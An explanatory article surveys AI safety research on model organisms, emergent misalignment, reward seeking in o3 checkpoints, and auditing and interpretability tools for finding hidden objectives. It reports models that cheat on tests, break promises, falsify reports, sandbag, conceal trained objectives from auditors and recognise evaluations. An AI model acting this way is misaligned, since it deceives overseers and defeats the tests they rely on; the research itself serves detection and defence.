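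To create a "model organism", a researcher chooses a feared failure, such as cheating on tests, and trains a model until it fails in that way. Changing one part of the training at a time then helps to show what causes the flaw. The researcher can also test remedies on a model that certainly has the flaw, whereas an ordinary model that behaves well after treatment may never have had it. Some model organisms exist mainly to test detection methods, such as the model with a hidden objective that Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released for auditing research. Researchers have also used AI to write training data that causes such flaws.

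### How a narrow flaw spreads

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on examples in which a user asks for coding help and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning it. The models learned to write insecure code, as expected, but they also gave hostile or harmful answers to some questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment because the wider misbehaviour emerges from training examples that contain only the narrow flaw.

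Betley and colleagues used control conditions to narrow down the cause. Models trained on secure code didn't develop the problem, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to produce it. When the training examples contained the same insecure code but the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class, the broad misbehaviour largely disappeared. The effect therefore seems to depend on what the examples imply about the assistant. An assistant that slips insecure code to an unsuspecting user is treating that user badly, and a model may learn to treat people badly as well as to write insecure code.

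Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule to see whether a model could learn the same narrow task without the wider damage. They found no schedule that taught the task equally well and produced a model that clearly behaved better elsewhere.

Zhang and colleagues also studied why the misbehaviour affects some questions much more than others. The original model's internal activity as it processed a question, before any harmful fine-tuning, helped predict how badly the fine-tuned model would answer it. The fine-tuning also changed the model's internal activity in similar ways on the training prompts and on the unrelated questions. This fits the idea that the model learns one broad change, which affects some questions more than others because of what the model had learned before fine-tuning. However, the earlier activity may predict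 this pattern without causing it.

No developer would fine-tune a product on insecure code, but developers do run reinforcement learning on many coding tasks, some of which have loopholes. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that reward hacking can have the same effect. Their model learned to cheat on coding tasks through reinforcement learning, and then also behaved worse in tests unrelated to the cheats. This is closer to what could happen by accident in ordinary training, because the grader rewarded the cheating and nobody had to write examples of a badly behaved assistant.

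Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable, which researchers call inoculation prompting, greatly reduced the spread, even though the model still learned to cheat. It probably works for the same reason as the security-class control, since a model that cheats with permission isn't disobeying anyone, so training doesn't reinforce disobedience. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a partial remedy that can still lead to undesirable behaviour in new situations. It cites Dubiński and colleagues, who found that common remedies can hide emergent misalignment until something in the context triggers it. A developer who tested the model without that trigger would wrongly conclude that the remedy had worked.

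Good behaviour can generalise too. OpenAI used reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios to strengthen beneficial traits, and reports broad improvements on dozens of benchmarks. The gains extended beyond the subjects the model was trained on and persisted under adversarial pressure. Like emergent misalignment, this suggests that models learn something more general than the behaviour in their training examples.

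### Why good behaviour doesn't reveal the motive

A model may score better on an alignment benchmark because it has become more honest, or because it has become better at working out what graders reward (reward seeking). As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, an honest model and a reward-seeking one can behave identically.

Machine learning has older examples of this problem. One program received a reward for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a game level. It learned to run to the right, which looked like learning to collect coins, and a researcher has to move the coin to tell the two apart.

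*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reward seeking from reward hacking. A model that skips difficult software tests out of fixed habit, without ever considering who scores its work, hacks its reward but doesn't seek it in this sense. A reward-seeking model may behave well if it believes that good behaviour will earn the best score.

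Sometimes a model's chain of thought makes its motive obvious. Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, asked a version of o3 for a random odd number. Stray data in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even numbers. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader, and answered 4.

But models don't always write down such reasoning. In tests designed to reveal reward seeking, two versions of o3 reasoned explicitly about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts, but took a final action aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. A researcher who relied on the chain of thought would miss some cases.

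Telling a model in the prompt what its grader rewards doesn't work reliably either. A capable model may disbelieve the claim or recognise it as a test. In one transcript, a model gave the reassuring answer that it should side with users, but its reason was that graders would reward it for doing so, which was the motive the researchers were trying to detect.

### Giving two copies of a model opposite beliefs

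Højmark and colleagues changed the model's beliefs through training instead. They used synthetic document fine-tuning, in which another AI model writes thousands of articles, memos, transcripts and textbook passages that treat a made-up fact as true. Researchers then train the model to predict the text of these documents, as in pretraining. The model can later use the fact even when it isn't in the prompt.

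The first experiments used coding style choices, such as whether to put text in single or double quotation marks. Neither is better, so a model has no independent reason to switch. The documents described the preferences of the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership, as well as those set out in a fictional European Union law that served as a comparison. Højmark and colleagues left out how AI models responded to these preferences, because a model might simply copy the behaviour it had read about.

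Teaching the model about one party at a time gave misleading results. In an early trial, Højmark and colleagues trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that EU law favoured a certain style. The model reasoned that the leadership must support EU law, so it adopted the style. Similarly, a model that learns that the grader rewards double quotation marks may infer that users like them too, and use them for that reason.

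The solution was to put two parties in conflict and train two copies of the model. One copy learns that the grader rewards double quotation marks and the developer prefers single ones. The other learns the reverse. Højmark and colleagues then compare how often the two copies use double quotation marks:

gap = R<sub>1</sub> − R<sub>2</sub>

R<sub>1</sub> is the rate of double quotation marks in the copy whose grader rewards them, and R<sub>2</sub> is the rate in the copy whose developer prefers them. The gap is positive if the model follows the grader and negative if it follows the developer. A general habit of using double quotation marks, or an increase caused by reading thousands of documents about quotation marks, raises both rates and largely cancels out. The model also can no longer please the developer by doing what the grader rewards.

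A simple difference between percentages can hide a strong effect when a model already does something nearly always or almost never, because the rate has little room to move. For the style experiments, Højmark and colleagues therefore used the difference in log-odds:

Δ = ln(R<sub>1</sub> / (1 − R<sub>1</sub>)) − ln(R<sub>2</sub> / (1 − R<sub>2</sub>))

On this scale, a rise from 50% to 60% adds about 0.4, while a rise from 89% to 99% adds about 2.5. The second change is larger because it cuts the exceptions from 11 in 100 to 1 in 100.

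### What happened to o3 during training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints of o3, versions of the model that OpenAI saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run. The run was meant to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training, so the results don't directly describe the o3 that OpenAI released. Each checkpoint needed 36 fine-tuned copies, one for each combination of six pairs of parties, three style choices and two opposite sets of beliefs.

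The checkpoints often sided with the grader, and did so more often as training went on. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late checkpoints, whichever party Højmark and colleagues set against the grader. The gaps between the other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less. The trend towards the grader was clear on short programming problems and on a task that involved keeping a promise, but smaller and less certain on two of the other main tests.

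Later checkpoints might have been better at absorbing the documents, or might have reasoned for longer and so had more chances to recall them. The small changes in the other gaps count against these explanations but don't rule them out, because if users and leadership influence a model about equally, the gap between them will stay near zero however well the model remembers their preferences. Højmark and colleagues checked several such explanations and found that none adequately accounted for the rise.

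They then replaced coding style with honesty. In this test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, but it can't complete its coding task without the tool. The table shows how often the two versions of each checkpoint broke the promise.

| What the documents taught the model | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing the task, and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
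| The grader rewards honesty, and OpenAI's leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |
| Difference | 16 points | 78 points |

The copy taught that dishonesty is rewarded broke its promise 87% of the time, about as often as the late checkpoint did before it saw any documents. The other copy changed much more, becoming mostly honest after learning that the grader rewarded honesty, even though it had also learned that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. So the late checkpoint could behave honestly, but whether it did depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded.

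Both copies of the early checkpoint broke the promise much less often than the original checkpoint had. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents mentioned honesty so often that they made both copies more honest in general, which is another reason to compare the copies with each other and not with the original.

A second test, in which the model faces negative consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator, showed a similar pattern. The model's beliefs about the grader affected its behaviour only slightly at the early checkpoint but a great deal at the late one.

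These results make high scores on alignment tests harder to interpret. A model like the late checkpoint might pass an honesty test because it correctly infers that the test rewards honesty, then behave differently when nobody is grading it. Training against dishonesty might also teach the model only to recognise when graders check for it.

### Checking the method against known motives

Nobody knows for certain what motivates o3, so testing the method on it can't show whether the method works. Højmark and colleagues therefore made three model organisms from gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights. They trained one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership, and checked whether the method could identify which was which.

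On short programming problems, the method identified all three models' motives. In one comparison, the grader-pleasing model used a particular coding style 81 percentage points more often when the grader rewarded it and users disliked it than in the reverse case. The method did less well with the user-pleasing model, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four tests. Højmark and colleagues attribute this mainly to the model, since gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader and learned its motive less thoroughly than the other two models learned theirs. This explanation is plausible, and the training did move the model towards users. But a user-pleasing model is the closest of the three to what a developer would want, so mistaking one for a reward seeker would be an awkward error.

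Two models from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, provided a more independent check. Redwood had used reinforcement learning to make models that cheat by editing the tests that score their code. The training raised gpt-oss-120b's gap on one style choice from 33 to 86 points, averaged over the three parties that Højmark and colleagues set against the grader. It raised Kimi K2.5's gap only from 2 to 15. This may be because Kimi learned to seek reward less strongly, as Redwood had already judged, or because the documents were about OpenAI, which may mean less to a Chinese company's model. The documents never mentioned the cheats, so the gpt-oss model seems to have learned a general tendency to satisfy graders, and not just a trick for editing tests.

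On 4 December, vigji (2026) reported in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* that the effect did not replicate in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after a similar kind of reinforcement learning. RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check scores the answers.

That could mean that Olmo's training didn't produce reward seeking, which would be good news and would show that reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect. It could also mean that the documents failed to change what the model acted on. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training extensively before they got reliable results, so they warn that a null result on a new model would be ambiguous. Researchers could investigate this by training Olmo to please its grader and checking whether the same documents then produce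 a gap. If they didn't, the original null result would be weak evidence about Olmo's motives.

The evidence for the upward trend comes from one training run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks. The honesty results are striking, and the checks on known motives make it likely that the method measures something, but neither shows how common the trend is.

### Why varied training might favour reward seeking

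A theory of how reinforcement learning selects among strategies could help predict when reward seeking will appear. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for describing the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. The researchers tested it on several reinforcement learning set-ups. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies, such as reward seeking, that work across many environments.

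*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion from a separate toy model. In that model, reward-seeking reasoning that is very rare when training begins can still become dominant by the end if there is enough variety. The boundary between the cases where it becomes dominant and those where it doesn't is roughly a straight line on logarithmic axes, so each tenfold drop in how common the reasoning is at the start requires multiplying the variety by about the same factor.

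The intuition is easier to see in an example that is much simpler than either model. Imagine that two strategies earn full marks in every training environment. One is a local trick that works only in that environment. The other is to work out what the grader checks and supply it, which works everywhere. At the start, the model gives the local trick 1,000 times as much weight. Each round of training doubles the weight of every strategy that earns full marks, and the developer can afford 12 rounds in total. A round in one environment strengthens only that environment's trick, but it strengthens reward seeking in all of them. The share of the time that the model ends up seeking reward is:

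share = 2<sup>12</sup> / (2<sup>12</sup> + 1,000 × 2<sup>12/D</sup>)

Here D is the number of environments among which the developer divides the 12 rounds.

| Number of environments | Rounds in each | Final weight of each local trick | Final weight of reward seeking | Share of reward seeking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 4,096,000 | 4,096 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 4 | 16,000 | 4,096 | 20% |
| 6 | 2 | 4,000 | 4,096 | 51% |
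| 12 | 1 | 2,000 | 4,096 | 67% |

Every row has the same amount of training, and reward seeking never scores higher than the local trick. Reward seeking wins in the last row only because it is practised in every environment.

The example assumes that what the model learns in one environment carries over fully to the others. If nothing carried over, variety would make no difference and the share would stay at 0.1%. A comment on *Physics of RL* points out that the argument depends on this assumption. It adds that reasoning about reward might also help a model find effective strategies faster, even if that reasoning works badly at first.

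The result also depends on the starting weights. If the local trick began with 10,000 times the weight of reward seeking, the share in the last row would fall from 67% to 17%. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* shows that the strategies a model tries first can determine what it eventually learns, because early success leads to more practice. This suggests that developers might be able to reduce reward seeking by changing the model before reinforcement learning begins.

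The o3 experiments can't test the prediction about variety, because they follow one training run and the researchers didn't vary its mix of tasks. A direct test would train copies of one model with the same amount of computing power, some on a few kinds of task and others on many, and compare how strongly each copy follows its grader. If the prediction is right, developers face a trade-off, because they also use varied training to make models more capable and better at unfamiliar work.

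The usual remedy for a model that has learned the wrong goal is to add training examples in which pursuing that goal leads to a low score. In the coin game, a developer could move the coin. This may not work on a reward seeker, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward will score highly on the new examples too. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* proposes accepting that flawed training may produce some bad motive, and steering the model towards a relatively harmless form of reward seeking. This is meant to make worse outcomes, such as a long-term drive for power, less likely. It is still only a proposal, and model organisms would be a natural way to test it.

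### Whether a planted flaw resembles a natural one

The main objection to model organisms is that a flaw researchers plant may differ from one that arises by itself. Højmark and colleagues accept that this may be true of their three models, which they trained on fairly few examples. This training probably taught the models surface patterns rather than deep preferences. If natural reward seeking is more deeply rooted, methods that detect or remove it in the model organisms could fail on models that developed it by themselves.

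Researchers can reduce this problem by letting the flaw develop under realistic pressure. MacDiarmid et al. and Redwood Research both used reinforcement learning that rewarded cheating, instead of training their models to imitate a badly behaved assistant. But a researcher who wants the flaw to appear may choose tasks that are unusually easy to cheat on, and an ordinary training run might never produce a flaw as strong.

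Another answer is to look for the same pattern in models that nobody made flawed on purpose, as Højmark and colleagues did with o3. The o3 checkpoints came from a real training run, but nobody knows their true motives. Researchers do know the motives of the model organisms, but can't be sure that those motives are realistic. Finding a similar pattern in both is better evidence than finding it in only one.

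The objection also matters less when the aim is to show that a kind of misbehaviour is possible. Betley and colleagues showed that narrow training can cause broad misbehaviour, and a single artificial case is enough to establish that, though not how often it happens in ordinary training.

The measurement raises a similar concern, because Højmark and colleagues fine-tune a model on synthetic documents and then draw conclusions about the original. They didn't broadly compare the two models on unrelated prompts to see what else had changed. They also doubt that the method will keep working, because a more capable model might notice that someone had implanted a belief and hide how it would otherwise behave.

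Researchers could also be studying the wrong flaw. A classic reward seeker wants a high reward on its current task, but Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several related motives are at least as plausible and carry different risks. Højmark and colleagues' measurement doesn't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to avoid being modified or to gain influence later. Both do what the grader rewards while it is watching. The difference would matter once the grader could no longer affect the model's future, because the second model would then have no reason to keep seeking approval.

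## Testing whether auditors can find a hidden objective inside a model

A model organism can also test investigators, because the people who trained it know what there is to find. For a blind audit in 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model with a hidden objective, then gave four teams three days to discover it. The teams did not know how the model had acquired the objective.

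The objective was a form of reward seeking. In reinforcement learning, developers often score answers with a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people would prefer. Marks and colleagues trained their model on synthetic documents about 52 supposed flaws in reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. They then trained it to exploit many of these flaws, and it began to exploit others it had only read about. They also trained it not to admit what it was doing.

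Three of the teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its answers, and it failed. The successful teams' methods included searching the training data, trying to provoke revealing behaviour, and examining the model with sparse autoencoders, which break its internal activity into recognisable parts.

The audit showed that people can find a hidden objective without knowing what to look for, but not that they need interpretability to do so. The training documents described the reward models' flaws outright, so a team that came across them had much of the answer without looking inside the model. The three successful teams had both the weights and the data, so the result doesn't show which mattered more. The team with the least access failed, but if one of the four teams was going to fail regardless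 of access, there was a one in four chance that it would be that team.

Auditors can also find a hidden objective from the model's outputs alone. In a follow-up study, Marks and colleagues tried several techniques on the model, already knowing what its objective was. In one, user persona sampling, the auditor has the model write the user's next message instead of the assistant's reply. The model had learned to hide the objective when writing as the assistant, but it sometimes revealed it when writing as the user. An auditor doesn't need the weights for this, only an interface that lets the model write the user's messages.

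### How researchers read a model's internal activity

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has a list of numbers called an activation. In Llama 3.3 70B, an open model common in auditing research, there are 80 layers, and each activation has 8,192 numbers. Activations depend on the text, unlike the model's weights, which stay the same from one prompt to the next. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares activations to activity in the brain, which also carries information that is hard to decode.

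The simplest tool for reading activations is a linear probe. A researcher collects activations from texts with known labels, such as harmful and harmless requests, and fits a formula that predicts the label:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + c)))

Here h is the activation, w is a list of weights (one for each number in h), c is a constant, and p is the estimated probability that the request is harmful. The product w·h is the sum of the numbers in h, each multiplied by its weight. If an activation has just three numbers, (2, −1, 0.5), the weights are (1.5, 0.5, −2), and c is −0.5, then w·h is 3 − 0.5 − 1, or 1.5. Adding c gives 1, so p is about 73%.

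A probe uses so little compute that it can be run on everything a model writes. But it needs labelled examples, so it can't find an objective nobody has thought of. It may also detect information that the model holds but doesn't use. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability for AI safety, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge researchers to be careful about what they conclude from the mere presence of information in a network.

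A sparse autoencoder doesn't need labels. It is a small additional network that learns to describe each activation as a combination of a few "features", chosen from a list much longer than the activation itself. Each feature has a direction, which is a list of numbers as long as the activation, and a strength, which is zero when the feature is absent. To rebuild the activation, the autoencoder multiplies each direction by its strength and adds the results. Training minimises:

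loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f<sub>1</sub> + f<sub>2</sub> + …)

The rebuilt activation is ĥ, and ‖h − ĥ‖² is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries of h and ĥ. The strengths are f<sub>1</sub>, f<sub>2</sub> and so on. λ sets the weight of the second term, the sparsity penalty.

Suppose an activation is (3, 4) and λ is 0.1. The autoencoder has three features, with directions A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8).

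| Features in use | Rebuilt activation | Reconstruction error | Sparsity penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| A at 3 and B at 4 | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| C at 5 | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C at 4.95 | (2.97, 3.96) | 0.0025 | 0.495 | 0.4975 |

Without the penalty, using A and B would be as good as using C alone. The penalty favours the single feature, which is easier for a person to interpret. The last row has the lowest loss even though its reconstruction of the activation is slightly off, so the penalty also makes the autoencoder's values for feature strength too low.

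After training, researchers label each feature by looking at the texts in which it is strongest, but the label may be misleading. If "French" and "cookery" often occur together, the autoencoder will tend to use one feature for "French cookery" instead of a separate feature for each, whether or not the model represents French cookery as a single idea. Barez and colleagues' survey also covers features that never activate, features that duplicate one another, and features that change when researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different random start.

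*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for identifying a model's features and then working out the processes, or circuits, by which they interact to produce the output. For a single prompt, researchers estimate how much each feature contributes to later features and to the next word. For example, a feature with a strength of 4 and a connection of 0.5 to a later feature adds 2 to that feature's input. The strongest contributions form a diagram called an attribution graph. Researchers then change some of the features in the real model to check that the output changes as the graph predicts. A group from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations has replicated and extended the work. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath compare the study of AI models to biology, since the mechanisms of both models and living things emerge without anyone programming them.

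In one case, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a calculation tool. The right answer was 491, but researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. According to the attribution graph, the model had already worked out the answer while reading the question. A feature for "ends in 91" from that earlier calculation outweighed a feature for "ends in 92" from the tool's result.

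### Handing the audit to an AI agent

Four teams and one model are too few to compare all these tools. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides a much larger test, with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B that were each trained to have one hidden behaviour. There are 14 behaviours, such as flattery, secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation, and four models for each. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from synthetic documents that described it.

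At first the models often confessed when asked, so Sheshadri and colleagues trained them not to. Some learned to imitate evasive answers. Others were also penalised for confessing, and these were harder to audit.

The auditor was an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model and set the model's instructions, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another AI model counted the audit as a success if any guess was right. The agent audited each model 16 times with each tool, for a total of 896 audits per tool.

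| Tool in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| User persona sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the reply, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Pushing activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools work only with the model's inputs and outputs. In each, a helper model writes a varied set of prompts, runs them and gives the agent the results. Without the helper, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat. The agent therefore seems to have benefited mainly from trying many different prompts, which it didn't do enough on its own.

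Tools that use the model's activations were less successful. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model. Pushing the activations in a direction associated with confessing worked better, as did activation oracles, which are language models that answer questions about another model's activations. On average, the five activation-based tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and only imitated evasive answers, but made almost no difference on the models that had learned from conversations.

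Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce good evidence without improving the audit. The agent sometimes used the tool too little, couldn't separate useful results from noise, or failed to turn the evidence into a guess. The agent ran on Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a stronger one might do better. The sparse autoencoder was also limited because it analysed the audited model's activity on only 50 general prompts. A loyalty that affects answers about one country may not show up in that activity.

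How the models acquired their flaws mattered even more than which tool the agent used. With the best tool, the agent succeeded on more than 80% of the audits of models trained on documents. A model trained on thousands of documents about its own behaviour can probably reproduce them when an auditor asks it to continue some text. On models trained on conversations and given the stronger training against confessing, the best tools largely lost their advantage. Marks and colleagues had also used synthetic documents, so their audit may have been easier than one of a model whose objective developed in some other way.

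*Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that a tool that helps auditors find planted flaws may not help them find natural ones.

Every model in the test has a hidden objective, so the success rates also don't measure how often the agent would report one in a model that has none. Suppose 50 models in 1,000 have a hidden objective. An auditor that catches 58% of them will find 29. If it also wrongly reports an objective in 20% of the other 950, it will produce 190 false alarms, and only about 13% of its reports will be correct. A company can tolerate this if it has a reliable way to check each report, but it needs to know the false alarm rate before relying on the audit to approve a model.

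The average success rates also hide differences among behaviours. Petri turns short written instructions into long conversations that probe the model. With its transcripts, the agent found a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 audits, compared with 17 using chat alone. But it found a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 audits with the transcripts, compared with 60 without them. Petri's standard instructions mostly concern high-stakes sabotage, so its conversations covered some behaviours poorly. Auditors who have time should therefore use several tools.

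*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes another blind audit, in which some of the models had learned to hide their abilities. The auditors didn't use sparse autoencoders, because training one for each model would have taken too long. The researchers later tried ready-made ones on two of the models and found signs that the auditors might have taken as evidence of hidden ability. But by then the researchers knew which models were hiding abilities, and they still disagreed about how useful the tool would have been.

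### Translating activations into ordinary language

A sparse autoencoder produces a list of features that someone still has to interpret. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a tool that outputs ordinary text. A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study.

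In each training step, researchers take an activation from a middle or late layer, the first model writes a description of it, and the second model tries to rebuild it from the description alone. If the description leaves out something important, the second model can't rebuild the activation well. Reinforcement learning rewards the first model for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, while ordinary training improves the second model's reconstructions.

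Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure the quality of the reconstruction by the fraction of variance explained:

fraction explained = 1 − E / E<sub>0</sub>

E is the average squared error of the reconstructions, and E<sub>0</sub> is the error from guessing the average activation every time. If E<sub>0</sub> is 0.8 and E is 0.24, the fraction is 1 − 0.24/0.8 = 0.7. The finished autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so the descriptions carry most but not all of the information in the activations.

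The training doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. The two models could have developed a private code in which, for example, the position of a bullet point carried information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

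But the descriptions often contain false statements. For example, a description of a passage on Korean history named a historical source that the passage didn't mention. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check these claims against the text, but that doesn't work for claims about what the model was thinking, which are the ones an auditor most wants to rely on.

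They therefore looked for other evidence. In one experiment, similar to the test that Højmark and colleagues had given o3, they asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number while the instructions indicated that even numbers would be rewarded. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the reward did appear in the descriptions of its activations. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, used the second model to turn both versions back into activations, and added the difference to Opus 4.6's own activations. This made Opus 4.6 choose odd numbers more often, and the effect was larger than that of a random change of the same kind. This is good evidence that the descriptions had captured something that influenced the choice.

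The tool has also helped to find out why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Its descriptions suggested that the model had inferred, from very little evidence, that the user was not a native English speaker. This led Anthropic to look for and find training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

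In the arithmetic example, the descriptions suggested that the model was relying on an answer it had already calculated, and the attribution graph confirmed this. References to deception appeared only at the point where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this to mean that the model had noticed the mismatch but had not planned to deceive anyone. This is plausible, but a claim about intent based on where a few words appear needs more support than the finding about the calculation does.

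Researchers can also use the descriptions to detect evaluation awareness that a model doesn't express. In a test that gave Opus 4.6 a chance to blackmail an engineer, the model declined, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But the descriptions referred to "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Nobody can observe what the model believed, so the researchers checked whether measured awareness changed as expected. It was higher in tests than in real use, and it fell when they made the tests more realistic.

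These checks are better at showing that the measurement responds to awareness than at showing how common awareness is. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as aware if the description of any of them referred to an evaluation. If 1% of descriptions did so by mistake, about 40% of transcripts would wrongly count as aware. The actual rate of mistakes seems much lower, at least in ordinary use, since only two of 50 transcripts from real coding work counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

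Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also returned to the model from the 2025 blind audit. AI agents with a natural language autoencoder were better than agents without one at finding the cause of the model's misbehaviour, and could succeed without access to its training data. This is stronger evidence for interpretability than the original contest, because the agents couldn't find the answer by searching that data. However, the result covers only one model, and its flaw came from synthetic documents.

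### Neurons or learned features

In March 2025, before the agents' audits, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results from using sparse autoencoders to detect harmful intent in users' requests. Probes that used the autoencoder's features did worse than ordinary linear probes on the activations themselves, including on requests unlike the training examples. The team decided to give sparse autoencoders lower priority. In December, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) described the team's broader move from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks towards solving specific problems and measuring the results.

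A poor result on one task doesn't make autoencoders useless for others. Researchers with labelled examples of harmful requests can train a probe on exactly the distinction they need, whereas an autoencoder learns its features without those labels. An autoencoder is more useful for helping researchers decide what to look for. But the results undermine the hope that its features are the natural parts of the model's thinking, since a method that had found those parts should not lose so much useful information.

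Researchers turned to autoencoders because individual neurons seemed impossible to interpret. A neuron is a unit inside a layer that produces a single number, its activation, and adds a fixed list of numbers, multiplied by that activation, to the layer's output. In a well-known example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading unrelated concepts across the same neurons. If that is right, researchers have to separate the concepts before they can study them.

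In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was mostly a mistake. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped discover some of the original examples. The image model behind them had design problems that made its last layers hard to interpret. With later design improvements, but the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to understand.

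Cammarata also looked at language models, treating a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". In the open model Qwen3-32B, an estimated 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and about 2% to 4% aren't yet understood. Many apparently unrelated jobs turned out to have a common history. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

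The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job, and Cammarata acknowledges this and warns against treating the figure as precise. Whether "iy" and "do it yourself" are one job or two depends partly on definition, and someone who knows how the neuron developed is more likely to call them one. Testing a label's predictions is a better check, because a label stretched to cover every case won't predict much.

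Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, ran such tests on another Qwen model. AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron, and a second AI model used it to predict, with 95% accuracy, whether the neuron would activate in a given passage. That is a good result, but the comparison was with random text, and it's much easier to tell a passage about Colorado from a random passage than from one about Utah. The agents also used the descriptions to write new text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is more impressive, because the descriptions had to work on text they weren't based on. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

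Anthropic published its own reassessment on 23 November. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model activates both for a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John". Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that facts are spread over many neurons, as earlier researchers had thought, but that most of these neurons represent something related to the fact.

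This doesn't quite show that each neuron has one meaning. The word "John" can refer to a cracking program or a biblical author, and an auditor would need to look at other neurons to tell which one the model is representing.

The whole computation may be hard to understand even if each neuron is easy to understand. Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the part of the model they studied, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons other models need to keep the rise in error within the same 2.9%. Across 23 open models from 270 million to 35 billion parameters, larger models generally needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number rose from about 14,000 neurons per token to about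 286,000.

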